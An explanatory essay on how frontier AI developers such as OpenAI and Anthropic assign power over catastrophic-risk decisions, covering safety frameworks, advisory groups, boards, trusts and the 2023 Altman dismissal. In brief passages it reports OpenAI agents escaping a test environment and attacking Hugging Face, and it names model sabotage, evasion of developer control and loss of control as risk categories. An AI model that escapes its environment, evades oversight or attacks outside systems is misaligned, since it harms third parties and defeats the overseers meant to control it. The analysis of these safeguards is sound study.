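# How frontier AI companies govern catastrophic risk: from advisory bodies to boards, committees and trusts with power

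## What separates a body that governs catastrophic risk from one that only advises?

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are among the best known. All three test their models for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, and have published rules on what they will do when a test gives a worrying result. The people who apply those rules usually do so under commercial pressure and with incomplete evidence. Some companies first turned to outside panels that could only advise. Several have since given formal powers to committees, a nonprofit parent or, in Anthropic's case, a trust.

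### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, enormous economic damage or lasting loss of human control caused by an AI system or its misuse. Lawmakers in California have put numbers on the idea. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

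- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

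Thresholds for catastrophic harm vary between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document, uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Read literally, that is at least forty times California's threshold for casualties and about two hundred times its threshold for financial damage. An accident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under California's definition and still fall below the framework's threshold, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms. A committee's mandate therefore depends partly on whose definition its members apply.

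There is more agreement on where the danger would come from. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a common grouping into weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack and autonomous behaviour by the AI itself. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack most closely, and adds a danger missing from California's three forms: AI that automates AI research. It sets its highest level for this ability at fully automated research. One sign of that level would be a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI reasons that at that pace its staff might no longer spot new risks in time, including the risk of losing control of the system. A later document, published to show how the company's practices meet the new laws,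 also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who holds power in a company

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other officers run the business day to day, and directors learn most of what they know about it from those officers. Directors owe the company a duty of care (they must inform themselves properly before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (they must put its interests before their own). In an ordinary company, those interests are largely the shareholders' return. A director who wants to block a profitable product because it might hurt strangers has to explain why blocking it would also benefit shareholders, at least in the long run.

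Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more legal protection if they turn down money for the sake of safety. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since October 2025. PBC status doesn't determine how much weight directors should give safety, and it gives the affected public no vote on who the directors are.

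Voting power need not match ownership, because a company can issue classes of shares with unequal votes. If the founders hold 10 of every 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founders own a tenth of the shares but cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, though an independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), may choose a majority of the directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders of its own to enrich. The Foundation owns 26% of the business but, according to Stokel-Walker, can appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

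A safety body can sit above or below the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a model that most listed companies use, in which the people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board independently of management. The specialists work for the executives whose plans they question, even if they are the best-informed people in the company.

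### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards each requires and who decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added a further set called Tracked Capability Levels.

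OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one. In 2025 it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate.

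Deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Staff set indicative pass marks in advance, run automated tests, and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the report and may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study. The scores inform this conclusion but don't settle it, because the group also weighs how sound the tests were and whatever other evidence it has. Whoever makes this judgement therefore holds much of the power.

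Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the RSP, which shows a comprehensive rewrite on 24 February 2026 and three further versions by the end of May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In August, OpenAI was looking to revise its own framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Some of these changes were clarifications, and frameworks need updating to stay useful. But a committee that enforces a threshold has less power than its title suggests if it has no say when management rewrites that threshold.

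### One doubtful model and six powers

Suppose a company has finished a model and plans to release it on Monday. Its testers have neither shown that the model has the Critical cyber ability nor ruled it out. This doubt is hard to avoid. Testers can prove the ability is there by getting a working attack out of the model, but if they fail, they may only have used the wrong method. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do.

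OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, rather than all work on the model. Anthropic had faced a milder form of the problem in February, over a threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Each company decided for itself how to respond to the uncertainty, and what anyone else can do in such a case depends on the powers they hold.

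The smallest power is the right to be informed. If members of a body with this right hear about test results before the decision, they can object in private, or resign and leave people wondering why. If they are briefed afterwards, it is too late to influence the decision. Anthropic has had to brief its trust regularly since April 2026. A briefing is also only as candid as the people who prepare it, and they are often the people whose decision is in question.

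An advisory body can recommend that the company hold a model back, but it can't block the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose others. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning and to let employees request a summary, subject to limits for sensitive material, so an executive who overrides a warning leaves a written record and may upset employees.

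Members with a right to demand information can order new tests or bring in an outside reviewer. This suits the example, where the problem is a missing answer. In the same April revision, Anthropic authorised the LTBT to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But if the release date stays fixed while the reviewers work, their answer may arrive after the public has had the model for a month.

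A body with the power to delay a release might hold the model for thirty days, or until the new tests are in. A delay is easier to justify on thin evidence than a ban, though management can sometimes wait it out. Much also depends on what happens if nobody acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. Under that rule, the model stays where it is if nobody acts. If a committee instead has to step in to stop a release, the model goes out unless members object, and they will tend to stay silent when they are busy, badly briefed or reluctant to make a scene.

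OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require the company to stop a release even if the model would otherwise meet the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. This power has no expiry date. In the example, the committee's members could stop the model without proving that it is Critical, but they would have to be willing to do so. The scope of their power also matters, because a ban on release leaves the model running on the company's own computers, where, as Gomez and colleagues point out, employees could misuse it, thieves could steal it, or the system itself could take harmful actions.

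The last power, to appoint and remove, works indirectly. Trustees who choose most of a board cannot, through that power alone, order anyone to hold back the model. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can withdraw the model, but this takes time. The threat of dismissal may work faster, because executives who know that the board can dismiss them have a reason to listen. The power is weaker, however, if the directors never get to vote on the release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

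A body governs catastrophic risk if it can delay a release that the chief executive wants, or remove the chief executive for going ahead. If it can do neither, it is advisory, however distinguished or knowledgeable its members are. This test covers only formal power. A trusted adviser can have more influence than a committee that has never used its veto, and the difference between the two kinds of body may not show until one of them disagrees with the chief executive about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

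### Five questions to ask of any such body

1. What may it decide? A body might control release, internal use or training, or it might settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or approve changes to the framework. Few bodies could do all of these, and a power over one can be worth little without another.

2. Who appoints and removes its members? A committee that the chief executive can reshuffle will find it hard to refuse the chief executive anything.

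3. What information and staff does it have? Part-time members with no analysts of their own must rely on management's account of the tests. This is a large part of Schuett's case for internal auditors who report to the board.

4. Who can overrule or abolish it? The answer may lie in a company's charter, in an agreement with a public authority or in a policy that management can amend, and these are not equally hard to change.

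5. Can outsiders see that it acted? In its November account of the safety reviews, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. That wording doesn't tell a reader whether either group examined any particular model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to make so little public.

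## What did the early advisory bodies do, and what did the dismissal of Sam Altman show?

From 2014 onwards, technology companies promised or created several bodies to advise them on the ethics and risks of AI. Nearly all could only give advice, and Google closed one within a week of announcing it. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had much more power, because its directors could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later.

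### From DeepMind's ethics board to Microsoft's Aether

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's members, powers or decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever restrained anyone. They know somewhat more about a later internal body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that the committee oversees the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The committee seems to consist of employees who serve on it alongside their main jobs.

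Google took a more public approach in 2019 with its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was purely advisory. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a report summarising their discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, and Google employees petitioned to have both members removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, said on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

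Microsoft kept its advisers inside the company. Its Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee had 20 members, advised the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI, and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. It was still active when Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, but its survival isn't evidence of influence, because executives have little reason to close a committee whose advice they are free to ignore.

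Axon makes tasers and other police equipment rather than frontier AI, but its ethics board is a useful comparison because it had much of what Google's council lacked. Axon paid the eleven members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. An outside group, the Policing Project, gave them staff support, did research and drafted reports. The board published two annual reports. In 2022, Axon announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

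Of the bodies in Schuett and colleagues' survey, only Meta's Oversight Board could bind the company that created it. The board has 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and it can override Meta's decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a trust, several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish the members by cutting their funds. But the board's binding power covers content moderation, and Meta's managers can still release an AI model without its consent.

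### What the designs lacked

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They argue from cases and research on risk management. They did not measure whether one design prevents more harm than another, and they do not recommend a single model.

They use Google's council as an example of choosing the first members badly. They suggest that a company should often let a special formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the initial members, as Meta did. After that, members should choose their own successors, since a company that keeps filling the seats can change the board's direction over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and a company should never be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions. These rules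 might have prevented the problems of the Google council's first week. But they would not have given the council any say over a release, and four meetings a year is very little time to understand a technical programme.

Axon chose its ethics board's members well enough for the board to work for three years, but the board's responsibilities were a problem. An ethics board can advise directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene. Axon's board members had no control over this decision, because management could announce a product before hearing their objections. They could still cause trouble for the company by resigning publicly, and most of them did, but that left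 almost no board to object to the next product.

Every choice of legal structure involves a trade-off. An internal committee like Aether learns more about what the company is doing, but senior managers can disband it, and its members risk their careers if they oppose a profitable plan. An external body is more independent and can make binding decisions if the company agrees to them by contract. Even then, the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company may accept. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to sign such a contract, because it would reduce their power.

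Voting rules can determine whether an ethics board acts. Suppose a ten-member board needs a majority of all its members, or six votes, to pass a decision. If only seven members attend, two dissenters can block it. If the board needs only a majority of those present, four votes are enough. A higher threshold makes it harder for the board to act, and under some rules a release goes ahead unless the board acts. The company may also keep a right to override the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors could override a decision only by a majority at least as large as the ethics board's majority for it.

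Finally, members' resources determine what they can find out. Managers can withhold test results, send them late or bury the important part in a long document. Members can protect themselves by building relationships with employees they trust, commissioning outside audits and checking one source against another, but part-time members seldom have time for this. A well-resourced board also creates a risk, because staff who rely on it to catch mistakes may check their own work less carefully. Schuett and colleagues therefore see ethics boards as an extra layer of protection that mostly duplicates other work and cannot replace it, but is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

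### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the board's task as reviewing new models before release. This role put it much closer to release decisions than Google's council or Aether, but it is unclear from this description whether a bad review could block a model.

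Some of the most detailed public evidence about the board comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, had sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the charity's purpose. His lawyers used testimony from former employees and directors to argue that the company had neglected safety. Two parts of the testimony concern the Deployment Safety Board, but they involve different models and different people and don't corroborate each other.

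Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need safety procedures that people reliably followed once the technology became more powerful. A shared board works only if both partners wait for its review, and Microsoft could release the model through its own product.

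The other testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's legal department considered a review by the board unnecessary for a new model. Asked under oath whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that Kwon's account differed from Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. That article credits the New Yorker with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also names it.

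Murati's testimony is about what Altman told her, an executive. It doesn't establish that he told the directors the same thing, or that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that it did, and he asked David Schizer, a paid expert and former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume so. On that assumption, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

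Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The court never decided who was right. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. She said building AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry. If she was right, the board's reviews were worth less than their place in the process suggests, even when everyone waited for them.

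### Sixteen to twenty-one November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its research, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and could choose and dismiss its chief executive. Investors had no vote on that board, not even Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to the company and supplied its computing power. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". Schizer testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

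In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside it. If Sutskever sided with the outsiders, they had a majority of four to two.

The board had been uneasy for some time. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that it had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any real communication with the directors (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs some caution. McCauley said she voted to dismiss Altman because of his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from other senior leaders (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury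 Told*, 2026). Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents that contributed to the decision.

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They asked Murati to take over as interim chief executive.

On Friday 17 November they announced that they had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he left the company the same day.

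Over the weekend the directors lost control of events. Murati, whom they had appointed interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification and stayed in close contact with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. McCauley and others heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying there had been "an evil coup". Fortune (2026) quoted a text exchange from the trial evidence in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad". By the end of Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside OpenAI.

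The staff revolt became public on Monday 20 November. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Nadella had publicly offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes, notes that Sutskever also signed, a few days after helping to remove Altman. Murati testified that she feared the company would fall apart and that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or xAI. Part of her plan to keep employees together was to rally them around Microsoft and another corporate partner, Salesforce.

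On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the newcomers lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Altman also told the court that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. The finding rules out the popular story that the directors had seen a frightening new model and tried to stop it. But the dispute was still relevant to safety, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's account of events can't oversee the company's safety work either, unless they have another source of information. McCauley made this connection when she testified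 that the board doubted its oversight of the business at a time when the stakes were about to get much higher.

### Was the power worthless, or did the board use it badly?

The pessimistic reading is that a legal power to dismiss is useless once employees and investors unite against it. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, who could leave. Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them, and it already held rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. If the directors had refused to back down, they might have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that by 2026 his holding was worth more than $50 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley, drawing on their experience, argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

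The board's vote did have force, because Altman lost his job and needed the agreement of the directors who had dismissed him to get it back. They used this to bargain over who would succeed them, and Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024. The employees' threat to resign was also unusually strong because a single company was ready to hire all of them at once and had the computing power and technology they needed to continue their work. Without that offer, employees who resigned would have scattered among rival employers, and Altman would have had less bargaining power.

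There is plenty of evidence that the board used its power badly. Its public explanation was a single vague charge. The board relied on documents from Murati and Sutskever and made Murati interim chief, then lost the support of both. Murati's position is unclear. The trial evidence suggests that she privately supported the decision at first, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Before announcing the removal of a popular founder, the directors needed to know whether his replacement supported it. They also needed an understanding with Microsoft, or at least some idea of what it would do. OpenAI's summary of the outside review, published in March 2024, also criticised the directors for acting on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

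Some of this was harder to avoid than it looks. If directors believe that a chief executive misleads people, giving him notice also gives him time to organise against them. Publishing the evidence could have exposed colleagues who had provided it and still worked at OpenAI. A better explanation also might not have changed many minds. Much of the case against Altman came out under oath in May 2026, and he kept his job. This suggests that the facts alone would not have been enough in 2023, though only weakly, because the complaints were old by 2026 and came from witnesses in a rival's lawsuit.

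The board's mistakes probably explain why it collapsed in four days and why even Sutskever deserted it, but a better-prepared board might still have lost. With a full explanation and a willing successor, the directors might have kept enough of the staff to hold out. Even then, employees would have had Microsoft's offer and their own shares to consider.

The crisis also did not test whether directors could stop a dangerous model. The board never told OpenAI to delay a release, and the employees who threatened to resign over the loss of their chief executive might have accepted a month's delay to a product. Dismissing him was the most disruptive power the directors held. The testimony about the Deployment Safety Board suggests that, for anything less drastic, they depended on executives and a business partner to follow the rules and tell them the truth.

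## Who inside each company decides whether a model is safe enough?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision after hearing from an internal advisory group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together. Neither company's board has to vote on an ordinary release. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have their own frameworks, which may divide this power differently.

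### One launch, several decisions

A safety framework splits the question "is it safe enough?" into several decisions. Someone decides whether a model needs testing, and someone uses the results to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, someone judges whether the safeguards are good enough. In the meantime, training may have to stop, and employees may have to wait to use the model in their work. The decision on whether to release the model comes last. Anyone who can grant exceptions or rewrite the framework can affect all of these decisions.

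OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model it labels Critical, but not one it labels High, so whoever chooses between the two labels also decides whether training can continue.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as test results, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

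Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without the pace of progress doubling. In July it decided that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend will probably continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. This is a sensible reading of the original purpose, but it means AI could do a large share of the company's research without the company crossing the threshold if something else slowed progress down.

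### OpenAI: the group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to AI agents that only employees will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It covers major changes to an existing model too, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. This is one of the few questions on which the group makes the final decision. The group also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how an ability could lead to severe harm.

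After a model is tested, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report with the results. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. OpenAI wants this report to list the ways the launch could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk.

OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. On misuse, staff might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. On misalignment, they might argue that the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own, or that its permissions are too limited for it to do damage. They can support these arguments with red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards.

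The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, found the directions for safeguards against misuse reasonable but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a safeguard will fail against an untried attack. But a vague standard gives more power to whoever applies it, since two careful people could follow the rules, read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions.

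OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risk. If the evidence could support either a month's delay or a narrower restriction on who gets access, this guidance favours the restriction.

The SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, which OpenAI says is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. This also lets a chief executive drop a member who raises objections by not reappointing them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a majority of members apparently can't outvote the chair.

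Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. There is a fair argument for this rule, since an advisory body could otherwise gain an unintended veto over a launch by never finishing its review. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies, for which OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure, so a chief executive in a hurry could release a model before the SAG had made any recommendation.

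Outside review is also optional. The SAG may ask independent experts to comment on the evidence. If OpenAI thinks a launch warrants deeper testing, it will have third parties test the model, provided such testing is available and feasible.

The board is the strongest check in the framework. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can separately order a release halted, has the right to see how the process works, review decisions and require reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. None of these powers requires leadership to get the directors' approval before a launch, so the directors have to learn of a doubtful decision and choose to step in.

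#### Exceptions and changes

OpenAI's own rules say it may relax its safeguard requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protections. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would then prevent less harm, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could use the competitor's. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

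These conditions are fairly strict, and the last one should make it harder for two companies to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other until none are left. Their weakness is that OpenAI has named no special approver for the exception, so the chief executive would decide under the ordinary procedure whether the conditions had been met.

Changes to the framework itself follow the ordinary procedure. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board could reverse that decision like any other, but if it did not, the decision-maker could change a threshold that was blocking their own launch.

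### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

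OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. When OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, to Astra, on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI still used the Critical level on 5 November, for a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document published in May, accompanies the Preparedness Framework and does not replace it.

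By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and was asking for stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

These measures fill a gap in the April 2025 text, which provides for secure development of High models but has most of its requirements apply only at release. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November require someone to make a decision while the model is still in the research environment. But the framework may no longer describe how OpenAI decides, and outsiders know about the newer practices mainly from the company's announcements.

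### Anthropic: two executives decide together

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI notes. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy has enough resources, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and receives reports of violations.

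That is a lot of responsibility for one person, and some of these roles conflict. An officer who has approved a launch may later have to investigate a complaint that the launch broke the rules. Anthropic therefore lets staff take complaints, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all these complaints, including those that turned out to be unfounded.

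Since February 2026, Anthropic has organised its safety decisions around Risk Reports. It publishes one every three to six months, and each covers all of its publicly available models, together with any internal model whose risks are significantly greater than those it has analysed before. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
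3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with these comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
4. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The third step seems to require both executives to agree, so the officer could block a launch by refusing. Anthropic has set no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. It describes the officer simply as "a designated member of staff" and has not given the post a fixed term or any special protection from dismissal. An officer with a strong reputation inside the company could probably sustain a refusal, but a newly appointed one who reported to the chief executive might find this much harder.

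In the fourth step, the directors and trustees see colleagues' criticisms, which tell them more than a bare announcement would, but they see them only after the executives have decided. At least 200 employees also receive the complete report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a minimally redacted version, so executives who dismissed a serious objection would have to expect many colleagues to know about it.

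#### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic also has rules for models that appear between Risk Reports. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In the next Risk Report, it must then look back at such internal uses and consider whether they still seem reasonable.

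These duties require a company to explain its decision, but not to get anyone else's consent. Employees could be using a risky model for weeks before the public learned of it. The 30 days also start only when the company itself reaches a conclusion, so a cautious company gets no more time than one that is slow to decide.

#### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little danger when other companies' models pose similar risks. Competing companies can each use this argument to justify going ahead, so it makes sense to require additional approval when a decision relies on it.

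The rule depends on what counts as a major role, and Anthropic has not said who decides that. In practice, the two executives who approve the report probably judge this first. If they concluded that the safeguards were adequate on their own and mentioned competitors only as a supporting point, they would not need the additional approvals.

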